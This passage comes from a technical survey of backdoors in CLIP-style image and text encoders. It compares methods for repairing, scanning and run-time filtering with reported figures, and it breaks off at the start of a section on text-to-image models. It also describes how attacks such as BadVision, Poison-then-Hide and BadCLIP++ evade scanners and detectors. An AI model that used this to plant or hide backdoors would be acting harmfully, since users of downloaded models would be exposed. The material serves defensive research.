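$L$ is the usual contrastive loss, $x_i^{g}$ is the copy of picture $i$ with the whole-image change, and $x_i^{p}$ is the copy with the patch. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes training treat the clean embedding as fixed. Without it, training could lower the loss by moving the clean embedding towards the disturbed one.

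In an example with invented numbers, the whole-image change to a bus photo lowers the similarity to the original embedding to 0.4, and the patch lowers it to 0.5. Each loss is one minus the similarity, so the two losses are 0.6 and 0.5, which add 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 to the contrastive loss. If training raises both similarities to 0.9, the added amount falls to 0.16. GARD then searches for new perturbations against the updated encoder, and the cycle repeats for ten passes over the trusted photos.

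Repairing the encoder requires both patch and whole-image probes. BadCLIP's attack success rate (ASR) remained at 99.84% without the patch probe, and BadVision's remained at 36.63% without the whole-image probe. Ordinary adversarial training, which used only whole-image changes, left BadCLIP's ASR at 76.58% on a ResNet-50.

GARD's results also weaken Sun and colleagues' conclusion that reconstructing the trigger is indispensable, because GARD works without it. They based that conclusion on an experiment in which they skipped reconstruction and fine-tuned on the universal perturbation itself, which left BadCLIP with an ASR of 54.33%. GARD may succeed because it makes a new perturbation for each image as the encoder changes, or because it isn't limited to a few selected neurons.

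### The methods side by side

Wang and colleagues ran six attacks on two encoders and repaired all twelve poisoned models with each method. Only GARD lowered the ASR below 1% in all twelve. The averages below are calculated from their figures, and "worst ASR" is the highest ASR that remained after repair across the six attacks.

| | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data | 500,000 web pairs | 500,000 web pairs | 50,000 ImageNet photos | 20,000 ImageNet photos |
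| Runtime on one graphics processor | 215 minutes | 148 minutes | 93 minutes | 43 minutes |
| ViT-B/32: average accuracy (60.9% before repair) | 55.0% | 53.0% | 58.0% | 59.9% |
| ViT-B/32: worst ASR | 77.48% (BadCLIP) | 43.16% (SIG) | 55.70% (BadVision) | 0.88% (SIG) |
| ResNet-50: average accuracy (57.3% before repair) | 52.5% | 49.6% | 51.8% | 54.0% |
| ResNet-50: worst ASR | 28.74% (BadVision) | 2.50% (BadCLIP) | 33.45% (BadVision) | 0.45% (SIG) |

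The methods use trusted data of different sizes and kinds, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ViT-B/32 tests with the same 20,000 ImageNet photos for every method. After repair with CleanCLIP or PAR, BadCLIP, BadVision and the ordinary patch still had ASRs above 77%. InverTune did about as well as before, with a worst-case ASR of 52.16%. This comparison still puts PAR at a disadvantage, because PAR works much better with more data. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, its ASR on the striped patch was 76.8% with 50,000 pairs and 42.4% with 250,000. If Wang and colleagues kept ten passes over the data, PAR also had only a twenty-fifth of the training steps.

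GARD's lead in accuracy is probably due largely to its data. It trains on ImageNet photos captioned "a photo of a" plus the class name, and the test measures accuracy on ImageNet. Fine-tuning the BadCLIP model on these 20,000 photos with no defense raised its accuracy from 60.58% to 62.66%, whereas fine-tuning it on 500,000 web pairs lowered its accuracy to 56.99%. In a separate test on image-text retrieval, GARD used 20,000 web pairs instead. Its average clean score was 77.5%, the lowest of the four methods, compared with 80.4% for InverTune and 81.3% before repair. Two of its six ASRs were above 1%, at 1.88% and 2.56%.

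GARD is fast because it uses a small dataset. Its optimization steps make it take about five times as long as CleanCLIP per image per pass. InverTune and GARD both run in well under a day on a consumer graphics processor, so for most people repairing a model, the difference in running time matters less than the difference in the data they need.

PAR and InverTune did better in their developers' tests than in other teams' tests. Against BadCLIP on a ViT-B/32, Sun and colleagues report an ASR of 0.17% after InverTune, while Wang and colleagues measured 4.70%. For PAR in the same setting, Singh and colleagues report 18.2%, Wang and colleagues 19.59%, and Sun and colleagues 76.37%. The two later teams started PAR at a tenth of its original learning rate because Sun and colleagues could not reproduce its reported performance with the original setting on a larger dataset. The lower rate could weaken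 PAR, which depends on moving the model far from its starting point. All the figures for GARD come from its developers, so other teams may also find it less effective.

### What GARD needs from its trusted photos

Twenty thousand photos is close to the minimum for GARD. BadVision's ASR was still 15.91% with 10,000 photos and 87.59% with 1,000. BadCLIP was easier to remove, with ASRs of 2.10% and 14.62% respectively. GARD does not need photos of the attacker's target. When Wang and colleagues removed all photos of BadCLIP's target, mushrooms, its ASR was 0.03%.

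GARD's photos, like CleanCLIP's trusted pairs, must be free of the trigger. Wang and colleagues added pictures with the BadCLIP trigger, labelled as mushrooms, to the 20,000 clean ones. One such picture raised the ASR after repair from 0.82% to 19.03%, two raised it to 68.68%, and twenty raised it to 98.80%. Accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%, so it would not have revealed the problem to the repairer. PAR did better in a similar test, with an ASR of 10.7% after repair with 50 poisoned pictures among 250,000, but that test used a different trigger, a striped overlay. A person spending one second on each photo could check GARD's set in less than six hours.

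### Attackers who prepare for the repair

Each method's developers tested it against some form of adaptive attack. Singh and colleagues took a model that PAR had already cleaned, implanted the striped overlay again and ran PAR a second time to see whether the model would return to its original poisoned state, which PAR's objective allows. It did not, and the ASR fell from 98.0% to 0.1%. Accuracy was down to 48.2% after the two repairs. This rules out one failure, but the attacker did not optimize anything against PAR.

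Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows InverTune's losses and settings and trains the backdoor to resist reconstruction. In one version, the reconstructed trigger worked only 63.51% of the time, yet fine-tuning on it still lowered the ASR from 99.34% to 0.01%. Their attacks targeted only InverTune's second step. The whole-image version of BadCLIP, which Wang and colleagues built to mislead the first step, did far more damage.

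Wang and colleagues tested two strategies against GARD, each on BadCLIP and BadVision. In the first, the attacker repeatedly simulates the repair on a copy of the model and trains the backdoor to survive it. In the second, the attacker trains the model to react less to GARD's perturbations, so that the repair has less to correct. The ASR was at least 97.01% before the repair and at most 0.76% after it.

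The simulated repair, however, consisted of two training updates at a time, while the real one has about 3,000. An attacker with more computing power could simulate much more of it. She could also choose a trigger that neither of GARD's perturbations resembles. Wang and colleagues did not test WaNet, whose trigger is a distortion. Neither they nor Sun and colleagues tested the stripes, triangles and watermark text that defeated CleanCLIP.

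## Scanning a downloaded image encoder for a backdoor

Repairing a model usually lowers its accuracy somewhat, even if the model is clean, so users will want to check a downloaded checkpoint for a backdoor first. They have the weights but not the training data, and often have no fixed list of classes, because the same image encoder can be used in a search engine, a classifier or a chatbot that describes pictures.

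### Why older scanners need a list of classes

Neural Cleanse is a standard scanner for image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign nearly every picture to that class. A backdoor is a shortcut to one class, so the pattern for that class should be much smaller than the others. An encoder has no classes, so this search can't be applied to it directly. As Sun and colleagues point out in *InverTune*, a backdoor in CLIP works through the relative positions of image and text embeddings.

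An obvious workaround is to train a classifier on top of the encoder and scan that. Feng, Tao and colleagues (*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, 2023) tried this with an encoder whose backdoor made it represent every picture containing the trigger much like a photo of the house number 1. They trained three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each with two classifier scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS.

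| Classifier's task | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| house numbers | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| animals and vehicles | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| traffic signs | 1.49 | 0.36 |

The scanners found the backdoor only when the classifier's task included the attacker's target. They can also be used on zero-shot classification, since a list of captions serves as a classifier, as in InverTune's search, but the user has to guess a list that contains the target or something close to it. Feng and colleagues go too far in saying that the scanners cannot work on zero-shot classification at all because there is no classifier to scan.

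### DECREE: searching for a pattern that makes pictures alike

Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to work without a target. If a trigger moves every picture towards the same target, all triggered pictures end up close together. The team measured this on 1,024 random pictures. In a clean encoder, the average cosine similarity between pictures was 0.22 without the trigger and 0.29 with it. In a backdoored encoder, it rose from 0.24 to 0.99.

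The defender doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE uses trigger inversion to find a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A picture $x_p$ with the pattern on it becomes

$$x_p' = (1-m)\cdot x_p + m\cdot t$$

and for an encoder $E$ and a batch of $N$ pictures, the search solves

$$\min_{m,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x_p'),E(x_q')\big) > 0.99$$

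Here $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, so the search looks for the smallest pattern that gives all the pictures nearly the same embedding. DECREE then divides the size of the pattern it finds, $\tilde m$, by the largest size possible for an input picture:

$$\mathcal{PL}^1(E)=\frac{\lVert \tilde m\rVert_1}{\max_x \lVert x\rVert_1}$$

The scan flags an encoder if the size of the recovered pattern, divided by the number of colour values in the picture, is below 0.1. In a test on pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, which have 3,072 colour values, the real trigger was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels, about 10% of the picture. The recovered pattern had a size of 114, giving a ratio of 0.037, apparently because the encoder had learned only part of the square. Even a square covering 19% of the picture gave a ratio of 0.049. A clean encoder hasn't learned to give pictures with a trigger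 similar outputs, so the search has to replace much more of each picture.

Feng and colleagues tested 444 encoders, 111 of them clean. In most of the attacks the target was a picture. In the last row of the table it was a caption, as when someone plants image-caption pairs on the web.

| Encoders | Attacker's target | Backdoored encoders flagged | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained on CIFAR-10 | picture | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
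| trained on ImageNet | picture | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP | picture | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP | caption | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

DECREE caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders, with an AUC of 0.998. However, two thirds of the encoders were trained on CIFAR-10's tiny images, and all three misses were among the 36 attacks closest to web poisoning. Feng and colleagues explain that these attacks use several captions, such as "a picture of truck" and "a nice photo of truck", so the triggered images cluster less tightly. They also included only strong backdoors. For image targets, the attack had to succeed at least 99% of the time in a classifier built on the encoder.

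DECREE took 15 to 20 seconds to scan the CIFAR-10 encoders, while Neural Cleanse and ABS took between about 3 and 10 minutes, plus an hour to train the classifier they scan. DECREE used 1,000 unlabelled pictures, which need not come from the encoder's training data, and gave almost the same ratio with 50.

An attacker who knows the method can train the encoder to keep triggered pictures apart. Feng and colleagues simulated this by adding that goal to the attacker's loss with increasing weight. Each row is an average over ten encoders.

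| Weight on keeping triggered pictures apart | ASR | DECREE's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 69.9% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 31.0% | 0.276 |

The attack escaped detection only after its success rate fell by about 30 percentage points. The attacker had to pull images containing the trigger towards one point while pushing them away from each other, and these aims conflict. Other attackers have avoided this conflict.

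### Triggers of the wrong shape

DECREE assumes the trigger resembles a patch. It missed CTRL, an attack whose trigger spreads over the whole picture and which had a ratio of about 0.23. Feng and colleagues considered such triggers a minor threat because WaNet's distortion succeeded only about 10% of the time when they built it into an encoder. But they tested it on a small CIFAR-10 encoder with a picture as the target. WaNet worked almost every time in the CLIP models that Bansal and colleagues poisoned.

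Liu and Zhang (2025) introduced BadVision, the whole-image attack used in the GARD experiments, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. They report that BadEncoder, an older patch attack, was easy to detect, but DECREE could not detect BadVision effectively. The backdoored encoder behaves like a clean one unless the exact trigger is present, so a search that finds a different pattern gets an ordinary response. This fits the weak result Wang and colleagues got from GARD's patch probe.

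### AMDET: scanning the text encoder

A CLIP checkpoint also contains a text encoder, which DECREE does not examine. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the GARD team) proposed AMDET for backdoors whose trigger is a word or phrase. A text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one vector for each. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger dominates the other tokens and their vectors become alike, an effect the team calls feature assimilation. The average similarity between the vectors in a triggered prompt was typically about 0.8, well above the figure for ordinary prompts.

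Words are discrete and the trigger's length is unknown, so AMDET doesn't search for actual words. It inserts an invented vector $v$ near the start of each prompt $P$ and optimizes it to minimize

$$-\sum_{i,j}\cos\big(f_i(P\oplus v),f_j(P\oplus v)\big)+\lambda\cos\big(f(P),f(P\oplus v)\big)+\gamma\cos\big(f(P\oplus v),f_a(P\oplus v)\big)$$

summed over the prompts. Here $P\oplus v$ is the prompt with the inserted vector, $f_i$ is the output for token $i$, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The first term makes the tokens alike, and the second moves the output away from the prompt's normal meaning. The third moves it away from the output of an anchor, $f_a$, which is an earlier model of the same family that the user assumes to be clean.

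AMDET flags the model if the vector makes the tokens alike in at least 99% of test prompts and reverses the direction of the output in at least 95%. The shape of the loss around the solution must also pass a test, described below. One scan takes five to six minutes on a consumer graphics processor.

Wang and colleagues scanned 3,600 models they made themselves, half backdoored and half fine-tuned on ordinary captions. The overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.90%. The last column below is calculated from their precision and recall, assuming each test had equal numbers of clean and backdoored models.

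| Model family | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | 96% | 13% |
| SigLIP | 79% | 0% |

A false alarm on one clean CLIP model in eight is a high rate for a routine check. Separate tests on CLIP, apparently at the same settings, gave a precision of only 75.65%, which would mean false alarms on about 31% of clean models.

Without the anchor, AMDET detected no backdoored models. It is therefore suited to finding a backdoor that someone added to a trusted model. If the official model had learned a backdoor from poisoned web pairs, the anchor would have it too, and the third term would steer the search away from it.

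Wang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who penalizes assimilation during training. AMDET still detected 97% of these models, but the attack success rate had fallen only from 100% to 97.5%, so the attacker could have applied a much heavier penalty.

### CLIP-Inspector: a backdoor outside the encoders

Some companies pay a provider to adapt CLIP to their own classes by prompt tuning. The provider leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network that uses each picture to adjust the prompt vectors accompanying the class names. A dishonest provider can put a backdoor in this network. The trigger then hardly changes the picture's embedding but moves the text embedding of the attacker's class towards it. DECREE would not detect this backdoor, because the image encoder is intact.

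Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, return to searching class by class, which works here because the customer knows the classes. For each candidate class $c$, the method looks for one faint change $\delta$ to the whole picture:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4/255}\ -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\ne c}l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

$D$ is a set of 1,000 unlabelled pictures of unrelated things, and $l_c$ is the similarity between a picture and class $c$. The search tries to find a pattern that makes every picture in $D$ more similar to class $c$ than to any other class, without changing any colour value by more than 4 on a scale of 255. A backdoored class stands out because the pattern works on most new pictures and the loss falls quickly. CLIP-Inspector standardizes the pattern's success rate and the speed at which the loss falls across the classes,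 combines them into one score per class, standardizes those scores again and flags the model if any class reaches 2.

A threshold of 2 looks low. If the scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 50 would exceed it about two times in three, even in a clean model. In one experiment, Jindal and colleagues disregarded a score because the recovered pattern worked on fewer than half of the pictures, and a user would need a similar rule.

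CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets, with an AUC of 0.973. Neural Cleanse, adapted to the same models, had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing. CLIP-Inspector raised one false alarm, on a clean model for aircraft types, but the test included only ten clean models, so the false alarm rate is very uncertain. It missed two backdoored models, one for textures and one for satellite photos. All three misclassified models had trouble telling their classes apart. CLIP-Inspector also found all three backdoors that Jindal and colleagues put in an image encoder, so its use isn't limited to prompts.

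The recovered pattern can then help repair the model. Jindal and colleagues added it to a small set of clean pictures, kept the correct labels and trained the model for a few more steps. The attack success rate fell below 10% for every attack. They also ran the same repair without the pattern to see how much of the effect came from the extra training.

| Pictures used for the repair | Average ASR | Average accuracy |
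|---|---|---|
| no repair | 84.4% | 80.6% |
| clean pictures only | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| with a random pattern | 52.7% | 81.0% |
| with the pattern for a wrong class | 47.0% | 80.3% |
| with the recovered pattern | 6.1% | 80.8% |

The scan needs no labels, but the repair does. For an adaptive test, Jindal and colleagues modified an attack called BadCLIP, which is different from the BadCLIP in the repair experiments above, so that each backdoor responded only to its exact trigger. The scan still found 8 of 10 backdoors, and the modified attack succeeded 64% of the time, down from 99%.

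### Patterns that nobody planted

Scanners raise false alarms partly because clean models also have vulnerabilities. According to Jindal and colleagues, scanners that look for small triggers can instead find a universal adversarial perturbation, like the one InverTune computes in its first step.

AMDET found something similar in OpenAI's official CLIP. When Wang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the vector from this search, it generated nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt described. They found no sign of a planted backdoor in CLIP and attribute the effect to an inherent weakness of the model. They did not survey the checkpoints that strangers share online, so their result can't be used to estimate how many of those have backdoors.

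To separate planted backdoors from natural ones, AMDET changes the vector slightly in two directions and measures how the loss curves. Training on a trigger should leave the vector at a smooth minimum of the loss, while the loss around a natural backdoor should be irregular. AMDET flags the model only if at least 80% of the curvature values are positive. Raising this threshold from 60% to 90% improved precision from 63% to 78% but lowered recall from 100% to 90%, so the test does not fully separate the two kinds of backdoor.

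The birthday cake trigger in Conceptual Captions would be a hard case for this test, because the encoder learned the repeated image-caption pairs just as it would learn an attacker's. The user has reason to worry whether a trigger is accidental or planted, because anyone who discovers it can exploit it.

### What a clean scan means

A clean DECREE result means that it found no small pattern that gives many pictures nearly the same embedding. How much this lowers the risk that a downloaded checkpoint has a backdoor depends on which triggers attackers use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 shared checkpoints have a backdoor, and DECREE performs as it did in its original test. If all the triggers are patches, about one backdoored checkpoint passes the scan, so a clean result lowers the risk from 1% to 0.01%. If half of them are whole-image triggers that DECREE cannot detect, about 50 pass, and the risk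 is still 0.5%.

A flag is also weaker evidence than it seems. DECREE would wrongly flag about 180 of the 9,900 clean checkpoints, more than the backdoored ones it would catch. A flag is a good reason to repeat the scan with another method or choose another checkpoint, but not to accuse the publisher.

Each scan covers only part of what could be wrong.

| Hidden problem | Scan that might reveal it |
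|---|---|
| patch trigger in the image encoder | DECREE |
| faint whole-image trigger | CLIP-Inspector, if the target is on the list of classes |
| trigger word in the text encoder | AMDET, if a clean earlier version exists |
| backdoor in tuned prompts | CLIP-Inspector |
| one particular photo misread after targeted poisoning | none of these |

A clean result also applies only to the weights that the user scanned. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that stays inactive in the released encoder and becomes active after the user fine-tunes it on their own clean data, with an ASR of up to 97%. The attacker has to anticipate what the user will use the model for. Jin and colleagues tried seven defenses, including DECREE, and only CLIP-Inspector detected and repaired the backdoor, and only in CLIP models. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded encoder should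 therefore scan it again before using it.

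## Catching triggered images at run time: BDetCLIP and similar detectors

Some users of a CLIP model can neither repair nor scan it. They may have access only through another company's API, which takes an image or text and returns an embedding. Or the model may already be deployed, and changing its weights would mean rebuilding many stored embeddings and classifiers. These users can still check each incoming image and reject suspicious ones. This leaves the backdoor in place and aims only to block the images that activate it.

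### BDetCLIP: changing the text instead of the picture

Older run-time detectors disturb the picture. STRIP lays other pictures over it, SCALE-UP multiplies its pixel values, and TeCo damages it with noise, blur and compression. In each case the defender then examines how stable the predicted class is. Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, left the picture alone and changed the text:

1. A language model such as GPT-4 writes several accurate descriptions of each class, covering features like shape and colour.
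2. It also writes a short sentence that has nothing to do with the class. The altered text for "goldfish" is "A photo of a goldfish" followed by a remark about sunlight on a city street.
3. For each incoming picture, the detector adds up, over all classes, how much better the picture fits the accurate descriptions than the altered text.

Let $x$ be the picture's embedding, $b_j$ the average embedding of the accurate descriptions of class $j$, and $a_j$ the embedding of its altered text. With $C$ classes, the score is

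$$\Omega(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{C}\big[\cos(x,b_j)-\cos(x,a_j)\big]$$

and the service refuses any picture that scores below a threshold. Niu and colleagues reason that a trigger is usually a meaningless pattern of pixels. It moves the picture's embedding towards the attacker's class, but the result matches detailed descriptions no better than vague or irrelevant ones.

Take a photo of a dog, with and without the checkerboard patch, and a service with three classes. The similarities are invented.

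| Class | Clean photo: descriptions | Clean photo: altered text | Triggered photo: descriptions | Triggered photo: altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| banana | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| bicycle | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The clean photo scores 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.21. The triggered photo, which the model misclassifies as a banana, scores 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04. With a threshold of 0.10, the service would accept the clean photo and reject the triggered one.

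The score is simpler than it looks. If every embedding has length 1, each cosine is a dot product, and the sum reduces to

$$\Omega(x)=x\cdot w,\qquad w=\sum_{j=1}^{C}(b_j-a_j)$$

The service can compute $w$ once and store it, so checking an image adds only one dot product to the embedding the service already needs. Niu and colleagues scored 50,000 images in 3 minutes 8 seconds, less than 4 milliseconds each, while TeCo took more than ten hours. Writing the texts for 101 kinds of food cost $2.50 with GPT-4, and free models wrote texts that worked about as well.

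### Detection by attack

Niu and colleagues backdoored OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP with the fine-tuning recipe that Bansal and colleagues used. The table gives AUCs for attacks with "banana" as the target.

| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | BDetCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 77.2% | 73.7% | 82.7% | 93.0% |
| Blend | 11.1% | 69.2% | 95.4% | 93.2% |
| Clean-label patch | 80.3% | 69.0% | 79.9% | 93.1% |
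| Clean-label Blend | 15.0% | 85.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| SSBA | 35.1% | 51.5% | 49.6% | 92.7% |
| BadCLIP | 79.4% | 66.9% | 44.3% | 69.4% |

BDetCLIP is the only detector with an AUC above 90% for all of the first five attacks, though it is not the best in every row. Its AUC also depends on the target class. For the patch, it was 99.0% when the target was "ant".

The length of the altered text also affects detection. When the limit on the irrelevant sentences rose from 10 words to 30, the AUC for Blend with "ant" as the target fell from 88.7% to 64.4%. Niu and colleagues explain that long irrelevant text obscures the class name, so even a triggered image's similarity to the text changes. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't test for this, but can keep the sentences short.

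Triggered images are also more sensitive to wording than the method's rationale suggests. With the clean-label patch, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time when the classifier used the plain template "a photo of a banana", 0.4% with the detailed descriptions, and 78.5% with the altered texts. Detailed descriptions are not a reliable defense on their own, however, since they lowered the ASR only from 98.7% to 80.8% when the same attack targeted "basketball". They also reduced clean accuracy by about six points.

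Subspace Detection, a newer method by Song and colleagues (2026), also uses text to detect triggered images. According to Li and colleagues' *TraceGuard* paper, it compares a test image with variants of the text that the suspect CLIP model predicts for it. This comparison concentrates on the class that an attacker would have chosen, whereas BDetCLIP sums over every class. *TraceGuard* gives no detection rates for the method.

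### DeDe: rebuilding the picture from its embedding

BDetCLIP needs a list of class names, which an image search engine or a chatbot may not have. DeDe (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) uses only pictures. The defender trains a decoder network to reconstruct a picture from the encoder's embedding of it and a few small, randomly chosen patches.

If a trigger gives a photo of a cat the embedding of an aeroplane, the decoder uses that embedding and a few patches of fur to produce a cat-coloured aeroplane or something unrecognizable. The reconstruction differs greatly from the original, so the detector flags the photo. The random patches usually leave out most of a small trigger, so the decoder has little information for reproducing it.

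The decoder's training images need no labels and can come from an unrelated public collection. Hou and colleagues allow for a training set in which less than 1% of the images are poisoned. The method assumes that a decoder trained on this set can reconstruct the images the service will receive.

### BackdoorIDS: covering the picture bit by bit

*BackdoorIDS*, by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the density-based data filter), does without the extra pictures as well. They observed that a trigger draws nearly all of the encoder's attention away from the rest of the picture, so covering parts of a triggered picture changes its embedding very little at first. Once enough of the trigger is hidden, the encoder responds to the real content and the embedding jumps. The embedding of a clean picture changes more evenly.

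The detector divides the picture into 256 squares, covers them one after another in random order and encodes the picture at each stage, stopping when three quarters are hidden. It then measures how far apart the first five embeddings are. If $d_{ij}$ is one minus the cosine similarity of embeddings $i$ and $j$, their average distance is

$$\tilde P=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j\ne i}d_{ij}$$

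The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups embeddings that lie within $s\tilde P$ of one another, where $s$ is 50 for CLIP. The detector classifies the picture as clean if there is one group and as triggered if there are more.

In a made-up example, a triggered picture's first embeddings are 0.0002 apart, so the radius is 0.01. When the trigger stops working, the embedding jumps by 0.3, and the sequence splits into two groups. A clean picture's first embeddings are 0.002 apart, so the radius is 0.1, and every step in its sequence is smaller than the radius.

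Huang and colleagues compared the two image-only detectors on five backdoored encoders. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate. The Drupe attack makes the embeddings of triggered images blend in with those of clean images.

| Attack | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 89.01% / 18.50% | 95.78% / 17.38% |
| Drupe | 69.94% / 20.94% | 82.75% / 19.18% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 70.20% / 25.26% | 93.08% / 28.38% |
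| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 55.12% / 27.97% | 95.84% / 25.76% |
| BadVision, in the chatbot LLaVA-1.5 | 7.00% / 29.68% | 97.00% / 23.78% |

Against BadVision, DeDe flagged clean pictures four times as often as triggered ones. Huang and colleagues trained DeDe's decoder on STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 pixel pictures in ten categories, which may not have prepared it well for the detailed photographs in that test.

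BackdoorIDS catches far more, but it refuses about a quarter of clean pictures in the three tests on larger models. If each refusal counts as an error, the clean accuracy of the ViT-B/32 model falls from 61.39% to 46.92%. Huang and colleagues call this loss acceptable for the sake of security, but few operators of a public service would agree. Their appendix reports a better setting, in which using 64 larger squares instead of 256 lowered the false positive rate on the ViT-B/32 model to 6.67% and recall to 86.4%.

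### What each detector needs

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, proposed CLIPGuard, which cleans a suspicious image instead of rejecting it. It covers each cell of a grid in turn to find the areas that change the embedding most when hidden. It then searches those areas for the region whose removal most changes the embedding and its fit with the predicted texts, and paints over that region with plausible background. The lowest ASR they report is 1.05% and the highest clean accuracy is 86.34%, from tests on two image datasets with only ten classes each. The approach suits a patch better than a faint overlay, which has no single region to paint over.

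| Detector | Class names | Other pictures | Extra work per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDetCLIP | yes | a few clean ones, to set the threshold | one dot product |
| DeDe | no | an unlabelled set, to train the decoder | a reconstruction |
| BackdoorIDS | no | none | about 190 passes through the image encoder |
| CLIPGuard | yes, or other candidate texts | none | one pass per grid cell, more for each suspicious region, and the repainting |

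All four detectors work without the model's weights or gradients, but they need its embeddings, so they cannot be used through an interface that returns only a class label.

### A million pictures a day

Suppose a service receives a million pictures a day and 100 of them carry a trigger. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would reject about 10,000 clean pictures every day.

Niu and colleagues set BDetCLIP's threshold at the lowest score in a small set of clean pictures. If the service's clean pictures resemble the $n$ pictures in that set, a new one has a 1 in $n+1$ chance of scoring lower and being wrongly flagged. A set of 99 therefore gives an average false positive rate of 1%. Real traffic may include screenshots, scans and other things the set lacks, which could raise the rate.

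An AUC doesn't fix the recall at that threshold, but a rough estimate is possible. If clean and triggered pictures have scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, then

$$\text{recall at 1\% false positives}=\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})-2.33\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The first three rows below use this estimate, and the last two use the rates that Huang and colleagues measured on a ViT-B/32.

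| Detector and attack | Triggered pictures caught, of 100 | Clean pictures refused |
|---|---|---|
| BDetCLIP, patch with target "ant" | 83 | 10,000 |
| BDetCLIP, patch with target "banana" | 41 | 10,000 |
| BDetCLIP, BadCLIP | 5 | 10,000 |
| BackdoorIDS, 256 squares, BadCLIP | 96 | 258,000 |
| BackdoorIDS, 64 squares, BadCLIP | 86 | 67,000 |

A detector with an AUC of 93% may miss more than half of the triggered pictures at this threshold. Even in the first row, only about one refused picture in 120 carries a trigger. Checking 10,000 pictures by eye would take 14 hours at five seconds each. The service could instead send them to a second model from another supplier, which is unlikely to have the same backdoor unless both models learned it from the same web data.

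The detectors also differ widely in speed. At the speed Niu and colleagues measured, BDetCLIP would need about an hour to check a million images. BackdoorIDS took 0.2 seconds per image on a ViT-B/32, so checking a million images in a day would require three GPUs. For LLaVA-1.5 it took 3.2 seconds per image, which would require nearly 40 GPUs.

### Triggers that resemble the target

BDetCLIP did badly on BadCLIP because the attack breaks the assumption that a trigger is meaningless. BadCLIP's optimized patch gives images embeddings like those of real bananas, which match a description of a banana better than an irrelevant sentence. When Niu and colleagues tried to repair the model with CleanCLIP, the ASR was still 90.2%, but BDetCLIP's AUC rose from 69.4% to 90.9%. Even a failed repair can therefore make a backdoor easier to detect, though only for a defender who can change the model's weights.

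Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, tested their attack against five run-time detectors, including BDetCLIP and DeDe, and report detection curves close to the diagonal, which corresponds to guessing. The attack pulls triggered pictures into a tight cluster near the centre of the real banana pictures. A detector that sees only the embedding could not distinguish a triggered picture from a real banana photo with exactly the same embedding.

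DeDe and BackdoorIDS have more information, since DeDe also uses parts of the picture and BackdoorIDS tracks how the embedding changes as the picture disappears. The extra information was not enough for DeDe. BackdoorIDS was not among the five detectors, and Huang and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. It relies on the trigger failing abruptly, so a trigger whose effect faded gradually might go undetected. Its detection of BadCLIP on the ViT-B/32 also collapsed when they saved the pictures as JPEGs with a quality setting below 40. An attacker could exploit that if the trigger still worked after that compression.

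Both detectors also assume that the backdoor shows up in the image embedding. The backdoor in the prompt-tuned models that Jindal and colleagues studied acts on the text side, so both detectors may miss it. BDetCLIP can be adapted to this case because it uses both encoders. Niu and colleagues added the tuned prompt to their altered texts and reached an AUC of 97.7% on one such attack, slightly below STRIP's 98.7%.

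## Detecting backdoors in text-to-image models

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion uses the prompt at every denoising step, often 50 in total, so a detector looking for a trigger in the prompt can examine many intermediate results as well as the finished image.

### How a backdoor gets into an image generator

An attacker can backdoor a text-to-image model by planting training pairs, altering the text encoder, editing the attention weights or publishing an add-on file. The table gives one attack for each route, with the triggers that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used to test detectors in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*.

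| Attack | What the attacker controls | Trigger in the tests |
|---|---|---|
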